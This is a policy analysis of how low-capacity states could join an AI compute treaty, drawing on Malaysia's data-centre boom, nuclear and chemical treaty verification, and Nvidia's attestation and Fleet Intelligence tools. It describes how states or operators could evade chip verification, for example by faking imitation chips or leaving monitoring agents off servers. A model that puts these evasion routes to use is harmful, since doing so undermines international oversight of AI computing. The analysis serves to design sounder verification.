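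Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether verification is technically feasible. They leave out most of the difficulties a low-capacity state faces: what happens after someone detects a violation, and the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that they say may become obstacles before the technical limits do.

### After the alert

Suppose the verifier reports that 600 chips in one of the commercial data centres seem to be training a model that nobody declared. An official calls the operator, who replies that customer contracts are confidential. The state then needs the legal power to demand the contract, enter the building, copy the logs and order the operator to stop. The operator may go to court, where a judge will have to decide whether a signed message from a chip counts as evidence.

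A state may lack a law to act on what verifying chips report, a problem Malaysia faced before it had any such chips. On 12 November 2026 Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. The minister did not see what law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Even a perfect usage report from the chips would not have supplied that law. The government was then considering a law to let it monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. It also wanted applicants planning to build a data centre to disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips.

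Malaysia moved quickly once the United States acted. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that on 18 November the minister said the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the new American requirements after receiving them officially. A day later, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported a review of chip shipments with help from customs and enforcement agencies. By 1 December, The News International reports, Malaysia had ordered the operators of all 117 projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed and six affiliated firms, which the United States had put on its trade blacklist.

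A government can sometimes act through the data centres it has approved before it has a law for investigating their tenants. A small state could do this deliberately by making each data centre's operating permit conditional on answering the verifier's questions, admitting inspectors and stopping a computing job on request. An operator that refused would lose its permit, and the state would not have to prove a crime. Other members could write the permit's terms, but the state's own ministry would have to be willing to withdraw a permit from a company that employs local people and pays tax.

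Expiring licences would help with the urgent task of stopping the 600 chips, because the issuer could do so during the legal dispute. They don't help with fines, protection for the technician who reported the run, or compensation if the alert was wrong.

Wrong alerts could create new work for the state. If the ministry had to follow up on every ordinary job that a classifier mistook for training, the chips would replace a few inspectors' visits with a steady stream of correspondence. To avoid this, the verifier would have to ask the operator first and involve the state only when the operator's answer was missing or unconvincing.

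### Which states would save the most

How much a state saves depends mainly on how many AI chips it hosts, and public figures on this are poor. Epoch AI's ownership count assigns chips to companies, so a chip that an American cloud provider runs in Johor is counted under the provider rather than Malaysia.

Many states may have no cluster above the Scher draft's limit of 16 H100s, so they would have no chips to register under it and no data centres for inspectors to visit. A short declaration and a promise to report imports might be enough, much as states with very little nuclear material have simplified safeguards. Verifying chips would save these states almost no work, but it could help other members believe their declarations. If suppliers have shipped no chips to a country and none respond to checks from there, it probably has few new ones. Other members might still worry about old chips.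 A container of 100 H100s would be easier to hide in a state with no data centres, because it has little reason to employ people who would recognise one.

The hardware could save rich countries with many data centres a lot of labour, but they can also afford to pay people to do the work. The countries that can join only because of the hardware are therefore mainly those in the middle, which have attracted large data centres faster than they have built ministries to supervise them.

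Malaysia is the clearest case. It has drawn nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johor's 1,500 megawatts of capacity could power about 1.5 million H100s if all of it served AI, though not all of it does. The new American licence requirement also covers Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, all of them middle-income except Singapore, so it helps identify other cases. But the United States chose these countries because it fears that chips will be diverted from them, so the list is only a rough guide to where the chips are.

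If inspectors visited each site every three months, Malaysia's 117 approved projects would need 468 visits a year once all were running, while the imagined state's two data centres and one university would need 12. If location checks and usage reports allowed inspectors to skip three out of four visits, Malaysia would avoid 351 visits a year and the imagined state nine. Malaysia would also have to keep a far larger registry correct, with more resales, repairs and scrapped servers to record.

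Legal work does not shrink in the same way. Whether it has three sites or 117, the imagined state needs a law on data centres, a rule on identifying customers and an office that can answer another member within 36 hours. Malaysia can spread that effort over an industry worth billions of dollars, while the imagined state has to do nearly all of it for 4,024 chips.

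## What earlier treaties show about monitoring by instrument

Small states already do similar fixed legal work under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Two of those regimes, nuclear safeguards and the nuclear test ban, also use instruments on a large scale, so they offer some evidence of how much work cameras and sensors save a government.

### How states account for uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, under safeguards agreements with each state. In June 2025, 191 states had such agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The usual kind, a comprehensive agreement, requires each state to set up a national system to account for and control its nuclear material. The state bases everything it reports to the IAEA on this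 system.

The accounting works like stocktaking in a shop. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operator measures only 519 kg, someone has to find out whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error, a clerical mistake or a theft. The national authority reports the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with the plant's books and their own measurements.

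Cameras and seals reduce how much nuclear material inspectors have to remeasure. If a seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, inspectors can accept the earlier measurement. An IAEA summary from when 183 states had safeguards agreements in force lists 1,563 cameras, 24,800 seals and 1,097 systems that measure material without damaging it. The agency monitored 137 facilities remotely, about a tenth of the 1,314 sites under safeguards. Inspectors still carried out 3,011 checks in the field, which took 13,612 working days.

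In 2024 the IAEA again carried out more than 3,000 checks, at over 1,300 sites. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards has kept growing, so the instruments may have prevented an increase in visits, but they have not reduced them. Some instruments also create work for inspectors, who verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, according to the IAEA.

The savings also go mainly to the agency. A camera in a fuel store may save an inspector a trip from Vienna, but the national authority still has to license the operator, collect the accounts, send in the reports and let the inspectors in. The instruments are also of little use without the host's cooperation. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, complained in a statement on the IAEA's report for 2025 that Iran's persistent refusal to cooperate had left the agency unable to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared.

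Chips could automate more of the accounting than cameras have in nuclear safeguards, because chips can be counted individually and each can be identified by its own cryptographic signature. Uranium powder, by contrast, has no serial number, and every measurement of it has some error.

### Lighter duties for states with little to declare

Most countries have no nuclear industry, and full accounting of nuclear material would waste their officials' time. A state with very little of it, and none in a nuclear facility, can therefore sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends some of the duties in its safeguards agreement. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* says the aim is to lighten the burden while still allowing effective verification.

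The original protocol suspended both the state's duty to give the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out checks there. The IAEA thus had little means of confirming that a state still had as little material as it said. In 2005 the agency's board approved a revised version that suspends fewer duties and strengthens the rules on declarations and inspections.

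Twenty years later, 86 states had the revised protocol in force and 13 still had the original. The IAEA has stopped drawing any safeguards conclusion about those 13. They meet their legal obligations, but that gives other countries no assurance.

A shortage of officials probably does not fully explain the delay. The IAEA makes the change through an exchange of letters, although the new text adds reporting duties. Mayhew (2023), in *Understanding States' Experience in Safeguards*, stresses that the countries the agency approaches differ widely in their circumstances and face different obstacles.

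Experience with nuclear treaties suggests that even states with no cluster larger than 16 H100s should make a first declaration and accept an occasional visit under an AI treaty. Drafters should include both requirements from the start, because adding them later would mean persuading each government separately.

The IAEA also adjusts its effort to the risk, which saves work without new equipment. Its analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They class two years or less as near term and five years or more as long term. The agency checks shorter routes, and those involving more sensitive material, more often. By June 2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and the expected number of visits each year stayed the same or fell for almost all of them.

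The same reasoning would apply to chips. The university's 24 chips would take far longer than the 4,000 commercial chips to cross the Scher draft's prohibition threshold. Inspectors could therefore reasonably visit the university far less often, even if its chips could not report anything.

For states that have nuclear material to account for, the IAEA tries to strengthen the national authority. In 2020 it launched the COMPASS programme, which gives selected states tailored help with their laws, procedures and training. The IAEA reports that all seven states in the pilot adopted new laws, regulations or procedures. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana began receiving help in January 2024.

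Malaysia, which cannot yet identify who imports its AI chips, has had outside help with its uranium safeguards through the IAEA's *COMPASS* programme. A Malaysian nuclear official quoted on the programme's web page calls it a "game changer". Within two years it had helped the country find gaps in its safeguards, review its regulations, write technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improve staff training. This is good evidence that outsiders can strengthen a national authority fairly quickly when the government wants them to. But the programme depends on money from outside the agency's regular budget, and the pilot and the 2024 round together reached only 11 states.

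### Joining the test ban without watching for tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, comes closest to letting states join without monitoring anything themselves. By July 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, but it cannot take effect until nine more states ratify, including the United States and China (CTBTO (2026)). The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, already runs the monitoring system.

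An explosion would pass through the system roughly as follows:

1. Sensors around the world pick up shaking in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air. Other stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases.
2. A closed network of satellite, cellular and cable links carries the readings to a data centre in Vienna.
3. Software combines readings from different stations into a list of possible events, and analysts correct the list.
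4. Within hours, every signatory receives the time, place, depth and magnitude of a suspected explosion. Any radioactive traces that stations detect later help to show whether it was nuclear.

The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. At the end of 2025, 293 of the stations were certified, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Data from 22 stations placed North Korea's 2006 nuclear test within an area of 880 square kilometres. The 2017 test was much larger and more stations were running, so 189 of them contributed data and the area shrank to 109 square kilometres (CTBTO, *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat*, 2025).

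About half the signatories host no station, but they are entitled to the same results as the rest. A government that wants to study the results can set up a national data centre, usually a small team of scientists. Their work matters because the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna gives them data and analyses but leaves each state to judge whether a suspicious event might have broken the treaty. Belgium's centre, for example, writes reports on observations that may indicate a nuclear explosion. It has pooled expertise with its Dutch and Luxembourg counterparts since 2019, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry.

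In August 2025 about 2,000 people in 153 states had access to the data, an average of 13 per state. The other 34 signatories had no access but had still been able to sign. This is the strongest evidence from any of these treaties that central monitoring can reduce the capacity a state needs to join.

However, a state that never looks at the evidence has to take someone else's word for it. Under an AI treaty, the imagined state might receive a finding that 600 chips in one of its data centres did not comply with the rules, and it would need somebody able to question that finding. The CTBTO addresses this problem by helping countries build a small capacity of their own. Its *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* began in 2022 and concentrates on the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small islands. By the end of 2025, it had helped 17 states, including Somalia,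 establish or revive a national data centre, and had supplied equipment to 19. The CTBTO also gives the centres analysis software and trained around 560 people in 2025.

Governments keep some duties here too. Article III calls for national legal and administrative measures, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) notes, and the CTBTO publishes model laws to help. Members must also respond to one another's concerns about compliance. On-site inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, so no signatory has yet had to admit an inspection team under it. The inspectors would come from outside the inspected state. The CTBTO keeps a roster of about 240 trained people, most of them nominated by signatories, and planned a full-scale exercise in Namibia for 2026.

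Hosting a sensor can be harder than receiving its data. The treaty provides for 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which support the main seismic network, and makes the host country responsible for running, maintaining and guarding them. The CTBTO acknowledges that this is a significant challenge in developing countries where the station is not part of a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped, and in 2025 two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operation.

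Even a successful system is expensive to keep going. Signatories have provided about $3.1 billion since 1997, around 80% of which went on verification. Only 18% of the total paid for installing and upgrading stations, so the other verification work, such as operating the stations and analysing the data, has cost more than three times as much. The organisation had 340 staff and a budget of $139 million in 2025.

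### Laws that no instrument can pass

VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has to pass penal laws, regulate dangerous chemicals and report what it has done. Figures on the convention show that this legal work can take a long time.

Governments in the Chemical Weapons Convention have evidently found it much easier to name an office to carry out the treaty than to give it legal powers. By 31 July 2025, 192 of the 193 members had such an office, called a National Authority, according to the *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In the same report, 130 members had laws covering all of what the OPCW calls initial measures, 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had reported no such law.

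The initial measures are the minimum for a member with no chemical weapons and no chemical plants to declare. They include legal definitions, controls on certain chemicals and their trade, a list of prohibited acts, penalties, and rules that apply to the country's citizens abroad. A state with no covered chip clusters might need equivalent laws under an AI treaty. Without them, officials might have no power to make a company declare 100 H100s that it later imported.

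Progress has been slow. The OPCW (2021) counted 118 members with full initial measures, and the total has risen by 12, to 130, in the four years since. At that rate of three a year, the remaining 63 members would not all have them until 2046, 49 years after the convention took effect in 1997.

Members told the OPCW that they have few staff, high turnover and too little technical expertise. Some reported less complete laws than the year before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. But a lack of capacity is hard to separate from a lack of interest. A country with no chemical industry has little reason to spend its parliament's time on a chemical weapons law. Only nine of the 27 members without a reported law answered the OPCW's 2025 request for an update. The figures are also self-reported.

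The OPCW has no technical shortcut for any of this. It reviews draft laws, helps national authorities form partnerships with one another and tries to win over politicians. In the year to July 2025, it ran a programme to persuade four senior decision-makers from one member state that the necessary law mattered.

All 63 of these countries are still full members. A treaty can admit a state whose laws are not ready, so joining may take much less capacity than meeting every duty. That helps the imagined state join, but other members may not want to sell it chips until it has a way to deal with violations.

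### Why chips are harder to monitor than explosions

Monitoring stations in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion whether or not the country responsible cooperates. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian military test site, some nearby stations stopped transmitting. Russia insisted that the accident had no connection with the CTBTO's activities, according to the website Hiroshima for Peace. A government that shuts down its own stations still can't shut down those in neighbouring countries. But if it disconnects a cluster of AI chips, no sensor abroad will detect the training run. In this respect, chip verification is closer to nuclear safeguards, because in both cases the instruments are inside the inspected site, where the owner can obstruct them.

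An AI agreement would also have far more to monitor than the test ban does. The test ban's 337 facilities stay where the treaty puts them, and only ten nuclear tests have taken place since 1996, so analysts can study each test closely. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the world has about 5,000 times as many advanced AI chips as the imagined state's two commercial data centres. If ordinary jobs were equally common everywhere and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 31 a month in those two centres, it would wrongly flag more than 150,000 a month worldwide. A body with as many staff as the CTBTO would have to check about 460 a month per person, so software would have to settle nearly all of them.

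Usage data from AI chips would also be more commercially sensitive than seismic data. The CTBTO can give all its signatories the same readings because they reveal little about anyone's business. It also shares some with researchers, and by the end of 2025, 22 states had signed agreements to use its data for tsunami warnings. These uses give a government with no particular interest in nuclear tests a reason to take part. Usage reports from a commercial data centre could expose a company's customers or plans, so a verifier could not share them as freely. The reports also would not give governments an added benefit like tsunami warnings.

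These differences make the test ban a weaker model for usage meters, but it still shows how the work can be divided. An international body took over the measuring and most of the analysis, and countries with hardly any technical staff were able to sign. Under all three treaties, members remain responsible for national legislation and for answering other members. An AI treaty that used chips to save states measuring and analysis work would still have to help its weaker members with these duties, and COMPASS is a better model for that help than any sensor.

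The lessons of the test ban apply most directly to landmark servers, which would be few, fixed and spread across many countries, like the test ban's monitoring stations. If each host country had to maintain its own server, those in the poorest countries would probably fail most often, as some auxiliary seismic stations have. The AI agreement's common budget should therefore pay for repairs as well as installation.

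## Dependence on the companies that make the chips

The CTBTO certifies the stations in its network and runs the data centre that analyses their data. An AI treaty that relied on chips would have to use instruments that private companies design, sell and keep updating. The imagined state's 4,024 chips all come from Nvidia. Nvidia would not be a party to the treaty, but it could change what the state's compliance record shows.

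### What the maker keeps after the sale

Trusting a chip's signed statements depends on trusting the company that made it. Nvidia's documentation for switch trays, the units that connect AI chips within a rack, describes a chain of certificates. A root authority that signs its own certificate certifies an authority at headquarters, which certifies others at the factories. Each factory then certifies the keys in the devices it makes, so a verifier who accepts the root also accepts all the certificates below it.

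Nvidia also decides what counts as approved firmware. According to Nvidia, each firmware build comes with a file of the measurements that an unaltered chip should give. The company's validation service compares a chip's signed measurements with that file and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia can also revoke certificates, and its *GPU Claims*, a list of what a validation result can contain, includes a field for the reason a certificate was revoked.

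| The maker's control | By error | By refusal | Under orders from its government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | A factory gives two chips the same identity | The company sells the country chips without certified keys | The company certifies keys for chips that do not exist |
| Firmware | An update breaks the usage meter | The country's chips get no updates and become outdated | An update changes what the meter counts |
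| Validation | Sound chips fail | The company closes the country's account | An ally's altered chips pass |
| Revocation | The company revokes the wrong batch | The company won't revoke a stolen key | The company revokes every chip in the country |
| Choice of models | A design flaw spoils the feature in a whole generation | Cheaper models never get the feature | Favoured buyers get chips without it |

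The last two columns are hypothetical, but errors have already happened. Chips of the H100's generation can permanently switch off a faulty part of their memory and carry on working. This changes the measurements the chip signs. Nvidia warned that older drivers (the software that runs the chip) do not recognise the change as legitimate, so a sound chip can fail its check. If 1% of the 4,000 commercial chips needed this repair, 40 might look tampered with until the operator updated the drivers.

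A rich member could have its own engineers investigate the 40 failures, but the imagined state would have to wait for Nvidia to explain them. Treaty drafters could limit the damage by requiring a second check with current software before any failure goes on a member's record.

Building a separate verifier doesn't remove the dependence either. Intel (2026) runs a validation service that can check Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips together, but it forwards the evidence from the AI chips to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns an error. Intel also offers a version that compares the evidence with the approved measurements locally, but it still has to fetch those measurements and the revocation status from Nvidia.

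A chipmaker could refuse service to a state simply by closing its account. In 2025, Nvidia announced that from 15 August users of its validation services would need an access key, which requires an Nvidia account. Intel's documentation from June 2026 still describes the key as optional, but says that without one Nvidia does not guarantee the service and may throttle requests.

A verifier could keep copies of Nvidia's files in case it loses access to them. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product called Trust Outpost that stores the files on the customer's premises, for sites with no internet connection or strict rules on data. But customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it, and the copies go out of date. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the chip's certificate lasts until 9999, but the certificates behind the approved measurements expire in October and December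 2027. With the same dates, a verifier that lost access in December 2026 would have about ten months before the first of these expired, though its revocation list would be out of date much sooner.

A government's orders to a chip company could do more harm than a refusal, because that government will probably be a treaty member with chips of its own. It could order the company to certify keys for imitation chips that exist only as software. A data centre could then show the verifier thousands of idle imitations while its real chips trained a forbidden model, and a small member would have little chance of noticing.

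### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to a working version of this arrangement. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators, and Nvidia stressed that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service works in four steps:

1. The operator installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server.
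2. The agent sends usage readings to Nvidia's cloud. It cannot change the chips' settings.
3. On newer chips, Nvidia's validation service also checks signed firmware measurements, every day or on request.
4. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download an inventory report.

The chips' generation determines how much of this is signed evidence. According to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, monitoring now extends back to the A100, the H100's predecessor, but the firmware check still requires Blackwell or Vera Rubin. H100s can instead attest to their firmware in confidential computing mode, and Intel's service accepts them. The imagined state's operators would therefore have to run two systems to give a verifier both usage readings and a firmware check.

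How the software determines location is less clear. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the feature draws on the chips' confidential computing functions and does not use GPS. But the dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", such as data centres or countries, and in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* users assign the zones themselves. In later versions the agent assigns them automatically. A treaty verifier could not treat a label the operator chose as proof of where a chip is.

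The operator and Nvidia both have the data, since the readings go to Nvidia's servers. BIS can see records of the chips' identity and location in its audits. The host country's government has no role in the system, though an operator could send it a report. Since version 1.5, users have been able to request a PDF of the inventory with Nvidia's digital signature, and even a ministry without engineers could check that signature. It would show that Nvidia had issued the report, but not that the operator had enrolled every chip. If the operator left the agent off 12 of the 500 servers, the inventory would omit 96 chips and its signature would still be valid.

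The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and the operator can change that period. A treaty body that wanted a longer record would need its own copy. The open-source agent can save readings to a local file or send them to another server, according to its documentation, *Fleet Intelligence Agent*. This makes keeping a copy fairly easy, but the firmware check would still go through Nvidia.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, until then a voluntary service, for "non-US Neocloud providers" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips), so that customers could verify their products' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. The service then covered more than 100,000 chips, according to Nvidia. This is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips of all makes in Epoch AI's count.

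Nvidia's announcement left out much of what an operator would need to know. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the company has not given a start date, named the chip generations covered or explained what happens to an operator that declines. It is also unclear from the announcement whether BIS will receive data outside its audits.

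Nvidia may not need a formal penalty, because operators want its chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for chips. This is attractive for a low-capacity state, because a supplier's sales terms could get agents onto every server in the two commercial data centres without a new law or any inspectors. The university might escape the requirement, because it does not rent out its chips.

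For now, states depend on the chip companies for evidence, but not to keep their chips running. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia could not switch off smuggled chips if it discovered them through the service.

### The dispute over feasibility

A treaty body would also have to rely on chipmakers to know what their chips can do, and the industry has given conflicting accounts. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who was preparing a chip-tracking bill in 2025, told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already had much of the technology needed. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

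The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the resulting Chip Security Act in March 2026. SIA (2026) said it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", and warned that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips. But NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six other companies argued that the bill would speed up export approvals and increase sales.

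Foster described Nvidia's view differently in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster cosponsors the bill, so this is one side's account of a private conversation.

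However, other evidence supports it. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and less than three weeks after the interview Nvidia began requiring some customers to use a location tool. The bill is also less demanding than the association's wording suggests. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would allow facility inspections or company attestations instead of pings.

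Nvidia can probably build basic location checks for its recent chips. But the association was speaking for many companies, and some may have no validation service to build on. It is also unclear whether the checks would withstand a government determined to defeat them. Treaty negotiators would need their own tests, because a company's public position on feasibility may change with its commercial interests.

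### Several makers, and used chips

Suppose the imagined state replaces 1,000 of its 4,000 commercial Nvidia chips with chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The verifier would need a second root key, a second set of approved measurements, a second revocation list, and somebody at Huawei to answer questions about failures. If Huawei didn't provide these, inspectors would have to check the 1,000 chips. A state that bought cheaper chips could therefore end up with more administrative work.

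Even mixing chips from one maker can cause problems. One of Intel's programs for collecting evidence returns an error if any Nvidia AI chip in a machine is from an unsupported generation. Totalling usage is harder still if a training run uses chips from two makers, because the verifier would need meters that counted operations in the same way and a record of connections that covered both makers' chips.

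Political trust is a bigger obstacle than software. The United States would be unlikely to accept Huawei's word that a Huawei chip was compliant, and China already has doubts about Nvidia. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia denies that its chips have any. Using both companies' chips gives a state some protection, because the Huawei chips could still send compliance reports if Nvidia refused to validate the Nvidia ones.

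A second-hand chip keeps its factory key, so it can still prove its identity. But the maker may have revoked its certificate, or an earlier owner may have had its memory repaired in a way that makes the chip fail with old drivers. The buyer should run a validation check before paying. A university technician could do this with instructions.

Support may also end before the chip wears out. If Nvidia stopped renewing the approved measurements for an old generation, there would be no current measurements to check those chips against, even if their keys still worked. Treaty drafters could require makers to support verification for a fixed period or to give the final measurement files to the treaty body. Sales terms would have less influence here, since someone who buys from a dealer may never buy from Nvidia directly.

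### Opening the design and sharing the keys

Open designs would let outsiders examine the root of trust, much of which they now have to work out for themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how Nvidia's security mode works from scattered documents and experiments, and filled some gaps with speculation. Baker and colleagues want chip designers to develop open-source security components, have outsiders vet them thoroughly, and then build them into leading AI chips.

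A published design does not prove that a factory followed it. Baker and colleagues therefore list another research task: scanning a finished chip to check that its layout matches the published design. This takes chip engineers and specialised imaging equipment. The imagined state would have neither, so it would have to choose a foreign laboratory to trust. That would still be better than trusting only the manufacturer, particularly if laboratories in rival countries reached the same result.

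Sharing keys would reduce what any one party could do alone. For example, the treaty could name five keyholders, including the maker, and require three signatures for a firmware update or a revocation. The maker could not issue a harmful update alone, and two keyholders could not block a needed one. If all five had to sign, any of them could block a security repair. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for enforcement, in which several parties would have to approve any action.

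Shared signing does not solve the problem of imitation chips, because the factory would still certify the original keys. A treaty body could add its own certificate to each chip, but someone would have to inspect the chips first, preferably before they left the factory. Keyholders need secure equipment and a few well-trained people who can judge an update, so most small states would do better to rely on a shared keyholder than to become one.

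Common standards are further along. Nvidia's documents refer to industry standards for exchanging security messages and building device identities. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, describes how Nvidia distributes approved measurements, and its example uses a common format called CoRIM. If all chipmakers used the same formats, one verifier could read evidence from all of them. The state would need almost no extra expertise, only purchasing rules that named the standards. But a common format wouldn't give the state a reason to trust the company that signed the evidence.

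### Devices outside the chip

A treaty could also avoid depending on the chip maker by collecting evidence outside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, and think any one of them could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. They designed the layers for rules on thousands of AI chips running for months, so the layers would cover the two commercial data centres but not the university.

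| Layer | Role of the chip maker | Skills needed in the host country |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Controls the keys, firmware and validation | Data-centre staff who can keep software up to date |
| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | May have to explain how its chips communicate | Technicians to install and replace taps; engineers to analyse the data |
| Sensors for readings such as power use | May have to supply details of normal power use | Electricians; engineers to repeat parts of declared work |
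| Whistleblower programmes | None | Officials and lawyers who can protect a source |
| Interviews with staff | None | Trained interviewers and interpreters |
| National intelligence | None | An intelligence service, or a foreign one willing to share |

Taps and sensors could work with the imagined state's existing H100s. They add another company to depend on, but the treaty body could choose who makes them, buy from more than one manufacturer, and have rival states vet the same design.

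Analysing the data takes more skill than installing the equipment. Researchers still have to find a way to show, from the data that network taps copy, that a cluster ran only the declared work. Like proof of training, the sensor layer needs engineers and a trusted cluster to repeat parts of the declared work. Visiting technicians could install the equipment, and a regional centre could do the analysis for several countries if operators let the data leave.

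The three layers that rely on people need the least technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available. How well they work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those behind it. A technician in one of the commercial data centres could report missing agents on 12 servers without help from Nvidia. But in a country with weak courts, the technician may doubt the government can stop the cloud company from retaliating. A treaty body could take the report confidentially from abroad, and other members could offer the technician a job or a visa.

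## Who controls the system and what a state gives up

If outsiders run the landmark servers, read the meters and issue the licences, the imagined state needs fewer officials but has less control over computers on its own territory. A government might object on four grounds, each with a different remedy. Three of them already apply to ordinary inspections.

| Concern | With ordinary inspections | With reporting chips |
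|---|---|---|
| Foreign access to data about national computing | Inspectors see what is in the building while they are there | A foreign server receives readings every day |
| Foreign power to disable chips | Inspectors cannot switch anything off | Whoever issues the licences can stop the chips by not renewing them |
| No way to check or contest an accusation | The state's escort sees what the inspectors see | Software abroad draws the conclusion, and officials at home may see only the result |
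| Rules set by others | The state accepts the terms when it joins | The same, but a firmware update can change how the rules work afterwards |

The power to disable chips is the only new feature, and the one that would most help a state with slow courts. A government therefore has to weigh how much it distrusts the issuer against how hard it would be to stop a violation itself.

How much a state reveals depends on what its chips report. Daily usage readings from the two commercial data centres could show when a defence ministry started a large project. An attacker could use a list of chip locations to choose targets, and the Scher draft allows military strikes as a last resort. A registry that officials compile by hand creates the same risk. A certificate stating only that a training run stayed below a limit, as in the FlexHEG design, would reveal much less.

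### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to making some of these ideas law. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop people from smuggling American AI chips to China and other restricted countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists a vote of 42 to 0.

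Supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final defence bill, so the wording could still change.

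A version from 28 June 2026 gives a detailed picture of what Congress was considering. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered it as an addition to the House defence bill. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other that the department names. It could be any of the following:

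- regular audits or inventories at the site where the chip is supposed to be;
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another company that the department considers reliable;
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- another method, or a combination, that the department thinks gives significant confidence.

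The bill calls the company statements "attestations", although no chip signs them. An American company could use this option only if it kept secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The department could also require different methods for different regions and buyers. If an American cloud company ran one of the imagined state's data centres and a local company ran the other, the American company might be able to send a letter while the local one had to accept pings or auditors.

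The bill allows a choice of methods, which makes it less of a technical mandate than its opponents suggest but also permits weak checks. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or come at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman was criticising the March text, but the June version has the same wording.

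Huizenga's text has a looser duty to report diversion than the original bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes an earlier version that required exporters to notify BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism. Under Huizenga's text, the department's final rule "may include" a reporting duty, so the department could leave it out.

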